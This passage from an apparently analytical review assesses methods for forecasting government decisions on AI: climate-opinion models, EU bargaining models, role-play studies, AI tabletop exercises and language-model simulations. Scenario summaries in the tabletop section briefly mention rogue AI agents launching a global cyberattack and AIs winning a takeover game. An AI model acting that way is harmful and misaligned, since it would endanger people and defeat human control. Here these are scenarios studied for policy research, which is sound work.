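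Moore defends this approach for some purposes. A minister who asks what a €200 tax would do needs a model that takes the tax as an assumption, rather than one that predicts whether it will pass. But someone deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know how likely each scenario is to choose which to prepare for. Similarly, comparing the effects of two AI licensing laws doesn't require a model of voters, but estimating the chance that either will pass does.

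Peng, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *Climate policy models need to get real about people*, had called for more realistic politics in climate models the year before. The group, which included political economists and modellers, pointed to France, where a planned rise in fuel tax in 2018 helped trigger large protests and the government backed down. They listed eight political influences that modellers could feasibly add:

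- investors' fear of unpredictable changes in policy
- interest groups' effect on the choice between subsidies and taxes
- existing fossil-fuel plants and the power of their owners
- the unequal distribution of costs
- public opinion
- trust in political institutions
- trade and investment
- the competence of government

Peng and colleagues wanted modellers to build a set of models for different users rather than add all eight to every model, partly because large additions can make it hard to tell what is driving a result. They rated possible changes by how useful they would be to a given audience and how easy they would be to model, and found the quality of government particularly hard to encode.

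Moore's model represents public opinion in some detail, but it uses a single number, status quo bias, to represent lobbying, legislative procedure and plain inertia. A modeller can use that number to explore what happens if governments respond slowly, but not whether abolishing a veto point or weakening a lobby would speed them up.

### More parameters than the data can settle

The model contains eight feedbacks, and each needs at least one number for its strength. The first calibration used only two data series of about ten years each, and Moore thinks Pew did not ask its question every year. Both series rose gradually, so they mostly provide two rates of increase, which many combinations of parameters can reproduce, as in the invented example.

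Where several combinations of values fit the data about equally well, the result depends on the ranges of values the modellers tried. The 48% for the modal path therefore reflects both the data and those ranges. It is the share of runs in one cluster, not the probability that the world will follow that path.

The hindcast doesn't test the model independently either, because the team used the same decade to choose the parameters. Moore told Roberts only that, over such a short period, "the model seems like it's not going completely crazy". She is also almost certain that the same exercise 10 or 15 years earlier would have projected substantially more warming, because public support and carbon prices have risen since then. A projection to 2100 that can shift so much in 15 years depends heavily on recent trends continuing.

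Moore responds to the shortage of data by arguing that a feedback nobody has measured well still belongs in the model, because it may strongly affect the outcome. One example is the expressive force of law, meaning the effect of laws on people's attitudes. The podcast's host, the law professor Mike Livermore, doubts that this effect is large and mentions experiments with mixed results. Moore answers that it is zero in some of her runs. For this purpose, researchers need to measure the effect only if the outcomes depend on it heavily, so the model can help them decide what to study next. This is a good defence of using the model for sensitivity analysis, but it does not make the probabilities more reliable.

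She also warns against fitting the past too closely, because a model that can only reproduce ten quiet years can't produce a sudden change. That is reasonable, but the data cover only those quiet years, so the evidence for sudden change comes from theory and case studies.

### Missing backlash and a simplified state

Moore says that her team "built a model to be tippy" because they were looking for tipping points. They searched mainly for feedbacks that speed change up and left out some that slow it down. For example, the model leaves out the possibility that voters turn against climate policy when energy prices rise quickly. Moore acknowledges that including this would change the results.

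This gap matters more because Wlezien's thermostat research found that support for more of a policy falls once people get it. In Moore's model, the direct effect of policy on opinion is either positive or zero. A version that also allowed a negative effect would be a defensible alternative, so the model's optimistic results have not yet passed the substitution test.

Livermore raised another feedback missing from the model. Severe climate damage could weaken governments and make countries less willing to cooperate, which would lead to more damage. Moore agreed that this could trap a society in permanent crisis management and said she would like to add the feedback.

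Moore and colleagues measured policy only by carbon taxes and emissions trading, because nobody had converted all the other climate rules into an equivalent price. But Peng and colleagues observe that many politicians avoid carbon taxes and prefer regulations, such as fuel-economy standards, whose costs voters don't see. If a government responds to public concern with regulations, the model will count it as unresponsive. Moore and colleagues argue that the rate of change matters more than the level. This defence works only if carbon prices and regulations tighten at similar rates.

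Activists have a limited role too. Asked in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Novel new study offers hope for climate success* where grassroots campaigning fits in, Moore pointed to the social-conformity feedback, through which campaigners persuade more of the public. In this account, a protest works mainly by changing opinion, so an organised minority that frightens politicians without persuading anybody else would have little effect.

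### Work since 2022

Later that year, Moore and two of her co-authors defended the approach more broadly in a review, *Incorporating human behaviour into Earth system modelling* (Beckage, Moore and Lacasse, 2022). They argue that adding human behaviour need not make forecasts more uncertain, because the extremes become less likely if severe warming leads people to demand action and mild warming leads them to relax. They also concede that small changes in how a modeller writes down the same theory can lead to very different outcomes, and that most surveys don't repeat their questions often enough to constrain a model of change.

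*Multi-country evidence on societal factors to include in energy transition modelling* reports runs of a power sector model over past years in several European countries. Adding social factors improved the match with reality in most of them, but the best combination of factors differed by country. Differences between the people and firms making decisions changed the output most, whereas public acceptance, investment risk and the lock-in of old infrastructure were most likely to appear in the best-fitting versions. A modeller therefore can't assume that the factor that changes a model's output most also improves its accuracy.

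*When Simple is Enough* (2025) connected two versions of an opinion model to the same climate model, one with 100 possible opinions and one with only two, and concluded that two can be enough. In both versions, though, emissions respond to the average opinion. The result therefore supports the simplification for a government that reacts smoothly to the average, but provides little evidence about one that acts only when enough people feel strongly.

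Other recent models are not fitted to data. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025), which examines how a committed minority can overturn a social norm, states that its parameters, unless otherwise noted, are chosen so that opinion tips in about half of the runs. That is a sensible way to study how tipping works, but the 50% rate is an input rather than a finding.

None of the six components in Moore's model represents competition between issues. Newer survey evidence suggests that this omission may matter, and fitting alone would not reveal it. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (2026) compares yearly changes in the shares of Americans who call climate change and the economy top priorities, using 17 paired observations from 2008 to 2024. For each additional point the climate share rose, the change in the economy share was typically 0.82 points lower. Pew asks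 about each issue separately, so respondents could call both top priorities. The pattern doesn't prove that one concern displaces the other, but a recession could weaken the pressure for climate policy in ways the model doesn't capture.

### Which parts can be used for AI

An AI modeller could copy the fitting procedure almost unchanged. The AI Safety Camp team could run their equations with thousands of combinations of parameters, discard those that fail to reproduce recent years, and see which conclusions hold across the rest. Even with a short record, this would be better than judging whether the graphs look plausible.

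Comparable data on AI would be harder to get. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a yearly survey of opinion on modern chatbots has about four data points, covering fewer than half as many years as the climate team's data. AI policy also has no equivalent of the carbon price, a single number that can rise or fall a little each year, so a modeller would have to count binding rules or treat each law as a yes-or-no outcome. Beckage and colleagues advise choosing a model's variables to match the available data from the start. For AI, that means modelling the share of people who give a particular answer to a repeated survey question, instead of an abstract level of concern from 0 to 1.

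Pooling data from several countries would provide more observations, but the power-sector results suggest that one set of parameters may not fit them all. The countries would also be reacting to many of the same products and incidents.

The rest of the loop is less certain for AI as well. Moore and colleagues could rely on established climate physics, long records of falling energy costs and the Swedish study of the effect of a carbon price. An AI modeller needs a comparable estimate of how much a given rule slows development or reduces harm. AI also changes quickly, so parameters fitted to the public's response to chatbots may not describe its response to systems that replace whole professions. One of Moore's parameters might even have the opposite effect for AI. If people's sense of normal shifts over about five years, they will miss much of a slow change in climate but would almost certainly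 notice a change in AI that happens within two years.

For these reasons, modellers should not yet use an AI version to produce a figure like the 48%. They could instead report how far the data narrowed the plausible range for each parameter. If the range for political responsiveness is as wide after fitting as before, they have learned nothing about it from the data, and any probability that depends on it is still a guess.

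Moore also said that carbon prices over the following ten years or so would show whether the world was on one of the more hopeful paths. Others could test the model against those prices, since her team fitted it to earlier years. An AI modeller could test a model in the same way against next year's survey answers and new laws, and the first results would come much sooner because so much happens in AI in a year.

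## Predicting government decisions with formal models and role-play

Moore's projections will take a decade or more to check. Smaller government decisions allow a quicker and stricter test, in which researchers use rival methods to predict the same decisions and count each method's errors. Political scientists have compared mathematical models of negotiation this way, and a forecasting researcher has compared game theorists with students who role-played the people involved. In both sets of tests, elaborate theory did worse than many experts expected.

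### Data on 162 European disputes

The largest comparison is in *The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König. It covers 162 disputed issues in 66 proposals for EU laws. *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) describes how the researchers collected the data. They chose proposals that a specialist news service had reported on and that the Council of Ministers, where national governments negotiate, discussed in 1999 or 2000. They then interviewed more than 150 experts, mostly officials, who had followed the negotiations closely. The interviews lasted an average of 100 minutes and, where possible, took place before the final decision, so that nobody could adjust the reported positions to fit the result.

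The actors were the 15 member governments, the European Commission (which proposes laws) and the European Parliament. For each issue, the experts placed the actors with the most extreme positions at 0 and 100 and the others in between. They also rated salience, which here means how much a government or institution cared about the issue, from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated each actor's power from the voting rules, using an index of how often its vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

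Procedural models start from the legal rules on who may propose, amend and block a law, and assume that everyone uses those powers fully. In bargaining models, the actors settle most of the dispute before the formal vote, and the rules matter mainly because they give some actors more weight. In mixed models, the actors first make deals and then vote under the rules.

### A compromise between three governments

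One of the simplest bargaining models, the compromise model, predicts a weighted average of the actors' positions:

outcome = sum of (power × salience × position) / sum of (power × salience)

Suppose three governments are negotiating how strict AI inspections should be, from 0 (none, as at present) to 100. The numbers are invented.

| Government | Position | Power | Salience | Power × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
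| A | 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| C | 100 | 2 | 75 | 150 |

The predicted outcome is (100 × 0 + 150 × 40 + 150 × 100) / 400, or 52.5. Weighting by power alone, without salience, would give 32. Including salience raises the prediction because the most powerful government doesn't care much about the issue.

A procedural model gives very different answers. If the decision must be unanimous, A blocks any change and the prediction is 0. If two votes are enough and C makes the proposal, C needs only B's support. B wants 40, so it considers a strictness of 80 no worse than no inspections, and C can propose 80.

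### How the models compared

Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) report in *Evidence with insight*, the book's closing chapter, that the compromise model gave the best predictions in the contest and the procedural models the worst. Even a plain average of the positions often beat models with a stronger theoretical basis.

Schneider and colleagues attribute this to a norm of consensus. EU governments try to reach unanimous decisions even when a majority could legally outvote the rest. Alliances also shift from issue to issue, so a government that gives way today can expect others to give way when it cares more. Procedural models leave out this give-and-take because they treat each decision as a separate contest.

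Other researchers later ran more models on the same 162 issues. Several of these models use Nash bargaining, which predicts the outcome that maximises the product of all the actors' gains over a fallback. The table combines results from Schneider, Finke and Bailer with those from Bueno de Mesquita's *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011). The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual outcomes on the 100-point scale.

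| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nash bargaining with salience | 19.5 |
| Nash bargaining with positions only | 21.0 |
| Average weighted by salience only | 22.5 |
| Nash bargaining with domestic constraints | 22.9 |
| Average weighted by power and salience (the compromise model) | 23.7 |
| Nash bargaining with voting power | 25.5 |
| Median position | 27.2 |

The two sources differ by about a point on the error of the median, so small gaps in the table mean little. Still, adding realistic detail often did not make predictions more accurate. Nash bargaining became less accurate on average when voting power was added, and also when domestic constraints (how far each national parliament could restrain its government) were added. The result for domestic constraints gives some support to treating each state as a single actor when predicting the terms of a deal between governments, but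 the support is limited because the measure had only three levels.

The ranking also depends on how a forecaster counts errors. Nash bargaining with voting power was almost exactly right on 36% of issues, compared with 19% for the version with salience, but its misses were larger. Both came within ten points of the outcome on about 45% of issues, so even a leading model of EU negotiations usually misses by more than ten points.

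A model's accuracy doesn't show that its account of the negotiation is right. In the compromise model, actors who care more about an issue pull the outcome closer to their own positions. Schneider, Finke and Bailer conclude the opposite, that these actors are keener to settle and so make larger concessions. Models built on each idea predict fairly well, so a modeller can't use their accuracy to decide whether caring more about AI would strengthen or weaken a government in negotiations.

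Critics have objected that the experts' estimates contain too much error to tell most of the models apart. In the three-government example, if B really wants 45 instead of 40, the procedural prediction under majority voting rises by ten points, from 80 to 90, while the compromise prediction rises by less than two. Procedural models could therefore do worse partly because they magnify errors in the data. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) reply in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error* that such errors are unlikely to explain the bargaining models' lead.

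### Decisions missing from the data

The contest included only proposals that ended in a decision. It left out proposals that the Commission withdrew and those that governments were still arguing about when data collection ended. In the example, if A had vetoed AI inspections, the data would not have included the dispute.

The results therefore concern the content of laws that pass, and they don't justify leaving veto points out of a forecast of whether a law will pass. The data don't include cases like the DEFIANCE Act, which has stalled in the House of Representatives. A weighted average is better suited to predicting, for example, how strict an EU rule on AI will be once governments have committed to having one.

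The models also had unusually good inputs, because experts who had followed each negotiation supplied the positions. Scenario writers can't get this information for treaty talks set in 2029. Public opinion enters these models only if it has already influenced a government's position, so a scenario that begins with public alarm needs a separate explanation of how that alarm affects the government's position.

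### The 90% claim

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, developed a bargaining model in which actors can threaten one another. It uses the same inputs as the compromise model: positions, salience and influence. For each pair of actors, it works out whether A would gain by challenging B:

value of a challenge = s × [p × W + (1 − p) × L] + (1 − s) × W

Here s is B's salience, which the model treats as the chance that B resists, and p is A's chance of winning if B resists, taking allies into account. W and L are the values to A of winning and losing. If W is 1, L is 0, s is 0.5 and p is 0.6, a challenge is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.8, to A. A challenges B if the value of a challenge is higher than the value A expects from leaving B alone.

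Admirers often describe the model as 90% accurate. Bueno de Mesquita traces the figure to Stanley Feder's evaluations of the model's use at the CIA, and says the record covers more than 1,700 cases. He concedes that the 90% figure's meaning is less clear than he would like, because most of the reported assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out that Feder's 1995 evaluation also found that the government analysts who supplied the model's data were right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the more important comparison. Feder found that the model was exactly right in about 60% of cases, about twice as often as the analysts, and that it was right when the two disagreed.

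If Feder's scoring was sound, the model made analysts' forecasts more precise, which would be valuable. The 90% figure doesn't show this improvement, because the analysts who supplied the data matched it without the model. Anyone quoting the figure should also give the analysts' score.

In the EU contest, an independent test, the model did only slightly better than the procedural models and much worse than the compromise model. Its average error on the 162 issues was about 30 points, larger than the error from picking the median position. In a smaller test in 1994 it had matched or slightly beaten its rivals, a result Schneider and colleagues now attribute to good luck.

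Bueno de Mesquita defends the model by arguing that he designed it for disputes in which actors may coerce one another, whereas EU governments mostly cooperate. Schneider and colleagues accept that this may explain why it performed poorly. In 2011 he published a new version, in which actors are unsure how aggressive the others are. It needs an extra input, resolve, which measures how strongly an actor prefers holding firm to reaching a deal.

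On nine EU issues with data on resolve, the new model's average error was 8.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the salience-weighted average and 21.5 for the old model. But when Bueno de Mesquita gave every actor the same resolve score of 50, the new model's error rose to about 22, nearly twice that of the weighted average. Across the 162 issues, which had no data on resolve, the new model and the weighted average had similar errors, at 22.8 and 22.5. The new model was more accurate than the weighted average on the 37 issues where the EU had no existing policy to fall back on, which Bueno de Mesquita had expected to be more competitive. Its error on these was 16.9, compared with 19.4.

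The new model may well be better when its inputs are good, but the evidence is weak because its designer tested it on only nine decisions, after the outcomes were known. Talks between the United States and China over AI would be closer to its intended setting than EU lawmaking is, but applying the model to them would require estimating the resolve of leaders who have strong reasons to hide it. Until somebody tests the model on such cases, a modeller should run the weighted average alongside it and treat any large difference between the two predictions as a sign of uncertainty.

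### Students against game theorists

In 1999, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played managers of rival companies to see how a new market would work. They behaved so differently from what they had expected that the company ignored the result. A manager there later told Green that the role-play had correctly predicted what happened.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested role-play on six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a protest by artists over government support and a quarrel between American football players and team owners over revenue. Participants read a description of a conflict and chose from a list of possible decisions. Some, mostly students, relied on their own judgement, while 21 game theorists used their expertise. Others, also mostly students, each took one role and negotiated, typically for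 up to an hour, and the group's decision served as its forecast.

*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports much the same result as the earlier research, with role-players' forecasts right far more often than the others. Game theorists might have objected that the earlier conflicts did not suit their methods, so Green kept five of those conflicts and added three of a kind game theorists preferred.

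| Method | Correct in 2002 (six conflicts) | Correct in 2004 (eight conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 64% | 62% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 32% |
| Choosing at random | 27% | Not given |

Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a method called structured analogies, in which forecasters systematically compare a conflict with similar past ones. Forecasts made this way were right 45% of the time. Expertise made no apparent difference to accuracy, although the experts Green consulted had expected it to.

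Someone thinking alone has to imagine how each side will respond to the other's response. A role-play produces those responses, including the misunderstandings and anger that a formal model usually leaves out. Green similarly argues that game theorists must assume they can simplify a conflict drastically without losing accuracy, whereas role-play keeps more of its complexity.

The game theorists weren't a representative sample. Green contacted 558, but only 21 took part, and several who declined said that game theory did not suit the problems or that the descriptions gave too little information. Participants could also skip conflicts, which probably helped their score. Armstrong (2002) argues in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* that the biases in the design favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-play is probably larger. But Armstrong was not neutral,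 because he had supplied four of the six conflicts and most of the earlier data on them.

The small number of conflicts is a more serious weakness. In the nurses' dispute, 18 of 22 groups reached the real decision, but this counts as only one independent success because they all role-played the same conflict. Green also wrote two of the descriptions knowing how the conflicts had ended, and may have unintentionally emphasised the facts that mattered. The game theorists and other judges had the same descriptions and still did poorly, so the descriptions alone did not make the decisions obvious.

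Each conflict in the experiments involved a few decision-makers and a short list of options. The oversight committee's 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* is similar, and role-play could help a forecaster judge whether it is plausible. The experiments provide little evidence about how millions of voters would react to the leak that comes before the vote.

### Tabletop exercises about AI

AI tabletop exercises resemble Green's role-plays, but they imagine events that haven't happened, so nobody can check the results against real decisions. In *Intelligence Rising*, players represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu as they compete to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

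The facilitators found that governments usually reacted slowly, after the situation had already changed. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and they tended to side with their own country. The side losing a race often turned to military action. Leaders usually had to initiate cooperation, and players often deceived each other even after signing an agreement.

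These findings come from structured interviews with the three senior facilitators, not from a count of what happened in each game. The game also starts from conditions that resemble a race and is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the races that keep developing in it are weak evidence that one will happen in reality. The observation about slow governments is more credible because it fits separate evidence that most American policy proposals fail and that even popular ones can take years to pass.

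*Intelligence Rising* includes American elections, which many scenario models leave out. The facilitators report that elections disrupt long-term strategy, and that a transfer of power to the right can set back work on AI policy. They also found that even American players struggled to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties. The reported effect of elections could therefore reflect the players' own politics.

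RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series called Day After AGI about the aftermath of a crisis involving artificial general intelligence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Participants acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior US security officials, and recommended a response to the president.

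Participants who suspected China recommended measures that were incompatible with those proposed by participants who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI. They concluded that the government needs to be able to identify an attacker quickly, and many thought current capabilities would be inadequate for such an attack. This finding is useful even if the scenario is improbable, because several kinds of cyberattack would expose the same weakness.

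Nobody in the role-play represented the electorate. This is a reasonable simplification for the first hours of a cyberattack, when officials would have to act before anyone could poll the public. It is a poor one for judging whether an emergency measure would last, because voters, Congress and the courts would have time to respond. A second session, set three months later with those roles included, would show whether the committee's preferred response survived.

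### Two games with opposite endings

The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop exercise, and one player has described two games with opposite outcomes. In the first, which resembled the project's Plan A, the US executive was more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily.

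The player attributes this to America's greater leverage. With its lead in computing power, the United States could expect to win a race, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. In the first game, China could not even persuade trading partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second, China was worried but had little to offer an American government that was willing to take the risk.

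This is one player's account of two games, which may have differed in more than which country was competent. The person playing the AIs draws the AIs' goals at random from a range that includes harmless and dangerous ones. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

Even as an anecdote, it illustrates how much can depend on an assumption about the state. If an organiser ran ten games with a competent America and ten with a competent China, and each set ended like the single game described, humans would win half of them. That 50% would result from the organiser's choice of games and would not be evidence of the odds in the real world. A better test would keep the AIs' goals and the starting date the same, change only which government was competent, and repeat each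 version with several groups.

### A workshop that gave a probability

Experts can also estimate the probability of a government decision directly. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming the system first appeared in the United States by 2035.

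Under the workshop's strict definition, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and had to acquire the finished model. Regulation and close supervision did not count, so an agreement by companies to hire outside auditors, as under the White House accord of 2026, would not count either.

The participants' median estimates averaged 34%, with a 90% confidence interval of 11–61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium of laboratories, at 14%, and gave outright nationalisation of a company 4%.

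The organisers also provided base rates from 35 past American innovations. The government had led 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and 78% of megaprojects. Advanced AI could belong in any of these classes, so the base rate depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

Discussion barely changed the participants' estimates. They may have considered the main arguments beforehand, or three hours may have been too short to resolve a disagreement about which precedents matter. The 34% summarises the judgement of 11 people, and its wide interval is as important as the number.

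Unlike the result of a tabletop exercise, though, it answers a defined question with a probability that someone can later score. The workshop's organisers recommend preparing for both government-led and private development, which is sensible at any probability between 11% and 61%.

### From a role-play to a probability

An exercise can help officials discover options they hadn't considered, notice missing powers and practise working together. A single run can reveal that nobody knows who may order a data centre to shut down. Organisers would need to test players before and after the exercise to show that they also learn lasting skills, since facilitators' impressions are weak evidence of learning.

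Estimating a probability is much harder. If seven of ten runs end in a treaty, the long-run share for that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A thousand runs would narrow the range, and language models could make that many practical by replacing human players. But the result would still describe only that exercise, with its particular briefing, rules and players. To treat a 70% share as a 70% chance, a forecaster needs evidence that when about 70% of groups reach a decision, real governments reach it about 70% of the time. Green's eight conflicts are too few to check this.

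Organisers could start collecting that evidence by adding real, undecided cases to their programmes. For example, several groups could play the House leaders who control whether the DEFIANCE Act gets a vote in this Congress. The organisers would fix the list of possible outcomes in advance, keep the groups apart, and record a base-rate forecast and some unaided judgements alongside the results. One bill would prove little, but a few dozen such cases would begin to show whether role-play predicts government decisions on AI as well as it predicted the pay disputes and protests that Green studied.

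## Language-model simulations checked against surveys and the policy record

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can replace the human players in a role-play. They can also simulate a whole public, which no tabletop exercise can do. These simulations look much more detailed than an equation that represents opinion as one number, but few researchers have checked against what real governments did whether the added detail improves forecasts.

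### How a language model plays a part

To simulate a citizen, a modeller writes a short description called a persona, such as "a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican", and tells the language model to answer a survey question as that person. Repeating this with personas that match the country's mix of ages, incomes and parties produces a simulated poll.

A persona for a government or company describes its aims and powers, and sometimes includes a dated record of its past actions. In a multi-agent simulation, agents with their own personas exchange messages over several rounds and can change their positions. A modeller can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of how real people or institutions behaved.

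These simulations have grown quickly. *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists systems ranging from 25 agents in a small town in 2023 to a million users of a social network in 2024. More agents reduce random error, but they don't remove a bias that all the agents share. Suppose 55% of the public supports an AI law, but the simulated citizens support it 70% of the time. A poll of 1,000 agents would give 70%, plus or minus about three points. Polling a million would shrink that margin to 0.1 points, making the result look far more certain, but it would still be 15 points too high.

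### Simulated survey respondents

In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, the backgrounds of real participants in American election surveys and asked it how each had voted. Its answers closely matched the participants' own. They argued that a single model can reproduce the responses of many different groups when researchers prompt it with suitable personas.

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues got less encouraging results the same year. They compared several models' answers with those of 60 American demographic groups and found large mismatches, which persisted when they told the models to answer as members of a group. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT could reproduce Americans' average feelings towards various social groups, but its simulated answers varied less than real people's. The same prompt also gave different results three months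 later.

Too little variation is a serious fault if people act only once their concern passes a threshold. In Granovetter's bell-curve crowd, for example, a slightly narrower spread can prevent a riot. A simulated public could therefore have the right average and still fail to reproduce a protest movement. All three studies used models that are now old, so they are better evidence of what to check than of how accurate current models are.

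In their 2025 paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argue that researchers can solve the method's main weaknesses, including bias, lack of diversity and poor performance in new situations. Their suggestions include richer personas and training on social science data. They think simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, such as testing a hypothesis before paying for human participants. A mistake at that stage does little harm, because the human study will probably expose it. If someone simulates the public's response to an AI disaster in 2029, there is no later human study to catch the mistakes.

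Many modellers have not checked their simulations. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg of 35 studies that used language models as simulated people. In 15 of them, the only support for the results was that they seemed plausible. Plausibility is an especially weak test for a language model, which can write convincing text whether or not it is true.

### Ratings of imagined policies

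Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, looked for promising responses to three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For manipulation alone, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. A language model rewrote short stories about each harm as if a given combination of measures were in force. It then rated the harm in both versions, and a search program kept the better combinations and mixed them to produce new ones.

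To check the model's ratings, Barnett and colleagues asked 109 Americans to rate 18 stories. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79 for the severity of the harm, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. In an earlier set of stories, individual raters barely agreed with one another, so a model that predicts the average rating well can still be a poor guide to any one person's view.

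The result gives some support to using a model instead of a panel to rate stories. It doesn't show that any policy would reduce harm, because a language model also wrote the version of the story in which the policy was in force. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived harm, and recommend the results to policymakers only as a starting point.

Their simulation includes political and legal obstacles only through the research team's own ratings of cost and feasibility. When the team left those ratings out, the simulated state chose at least one measure they considered unworkable in two-thirds of the runs, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts.

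### Three controversies on Weibo

*POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated citizens with real behaviour by recreating three controversies from 2025 on Weibo, a Chinese social network. These concerned a public figure's luxury earrings, a harassment case at a university library and a restaurant chain's use of pre-prepared food. Each simulation had 1,500 to 2,000 agents, based on real users' earlier posts. At every step, an active agent updated its beliefs, formed a motive and decided what to post.

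A separate equation determined how many agents were active. In it, each post briefly makes further posts more likely, much as one controversy makes others more likely in the model of trust in AI-run institutions. Zhang and colleagues also supplied the real timeline of outside events, such as official statements and a leaked screenshot.

Simulated activity rose and fell much as real activity had, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.81. The language model contributed little to this match. In the earrings case, replacing the timing equation with a constant level of activity cut the correlation from 0.81 to 0.24, while removing the agents' beliefs cut it only to 0.76. A rule-based simulation with no language model also reached 0.81. In the other two cases, the full system did better than the rule-based simulation by six or seven points.

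The detailed agents were more useful for reproducing what people wrote, including the mix of rational and irrational posts. But an AI scenario writer usually wants to know whether and when a scandal will grow. In this test, much of that information came from the real timeline, and for a future scandal the writer would have to invent the timeline.

Zhang and colleagues then tested ways to calm the simulated public. Prompting every agent to empathise with the people involved raised the share of negative emotion from 84% to 88%, which they call an "empathy paradox". However, prompting only 30% or 60% of the agents lowered it to 79% and 81% respectively. The paradox may come partly from a rule in the simulation that makes agents absorb their neighbours' emotions. It is an interesting hypothesis, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on people.

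### Scoring forecasts when most bills fail

Le and colleagues compared forecasts with official records of AI policy, so their test is much closer to what a governance modeller needs. They first needed a fair way to score forecasts of rare events. Among nearly 83,000 bills from the US Congresses since 2015, they counted 558 related to AI, and 14 of those had become law.

A forecaster who predicts that every AI bill will fail is therefore right 97.5% of the time, without ever identifying a law. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving both outcomes equal weight:

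balanced accuracy = (share of successes predicted correctly + share of failures predicted correctly) / 2

The forecaster who always predicts failure has a balanced accuracy of (0 + 1) / 2, or 0.5, the same as someone tossing a coin. Suppose another forecaster marks 40 bills as likely to pass, including 10 of the 14 that became law. This forecaster is right about 10 of 14 successes and 514 of 544 failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. The second forecaster is more useful but has a lower raw accuracy than the first, at 93.9%.

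Balanced accuracy has a blind spot too. Of the 40 bills this forecaster picked, 30 failed. The F1 score captures such false alarms by combining precision, the share of positive predictions that were right (here 25%), with recall, the share of real successes found (here 71%):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result is 0.37. When there are two categories to predict, such as benefit and harm, researchers often calculate macro-F1, the average of the two categories' F1 scores.

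The 2.5% success rate for the 558 bills is far below the 33% for policy proposals in Gilens's data. Pollsters tend to ask about prominent proposals, whereas many bills attract little attention, and several bills may contain the same idea. Some of the 558 bills are also still pending. The 2.5% rate is suitable for modelling a randomly chosen AI bill, but a rate closer to 33% is better for a well-known proposal that could pass in any of several bills.

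### Predicting which AI measures pass

The GPS-Bench collection contains 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents from many countries. Le and colleagues tested forecasts on measures dated 2024 or later.

| What the forecaster used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction only | 0.86 |
| Description of the measure | 0.80 |
| Description and dated earlier events | 0.89 |
| Description and a multi-agent simulation | 0.96 (contaminated) |

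Forecasts of adoption based only on which government was considering a measure did better than forecasts by a language model that read about the measure's contents. Adoption in this collection depends heavily on jurisdiction, so a forecaster can score well by guessing that US federal bills fail and most other measures pass.

Giving the model information about earlier events that had prompted the measure raised its score to 0.89, only three points above the score from jurisdiction alone. An improvement makes sense because timing and political pressure affect whether a law passes. Its size is uncertain, however, since an appendix lists a score of 0.804 for a forecast that includes earlier events.

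Le and colleagues also tested the models on 329 US measures, which largely removes the advantage of knowing the jurisdiction. They supplied only the titles, because their own summaries revealed the outcome for most US bills. Balanced accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than chance. The test may be too hard, since a title contains little information, but the result still leaves no sound evidence that these models can tell which American AI bills will pass. It also raises doubts about the 0.80, because clues may have survived when Le and colleagues removed wording about outcomes from the summaries.

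### Remembering the outcome

Those summaries are an example of leakage, which happens when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. A language model can also have read about the outcome during training. It may then seem to forecast past votes very well but do no better than chance on the next one. Le and colleagues treat the 0.96 as an upper limit and not as a result because of leakage.

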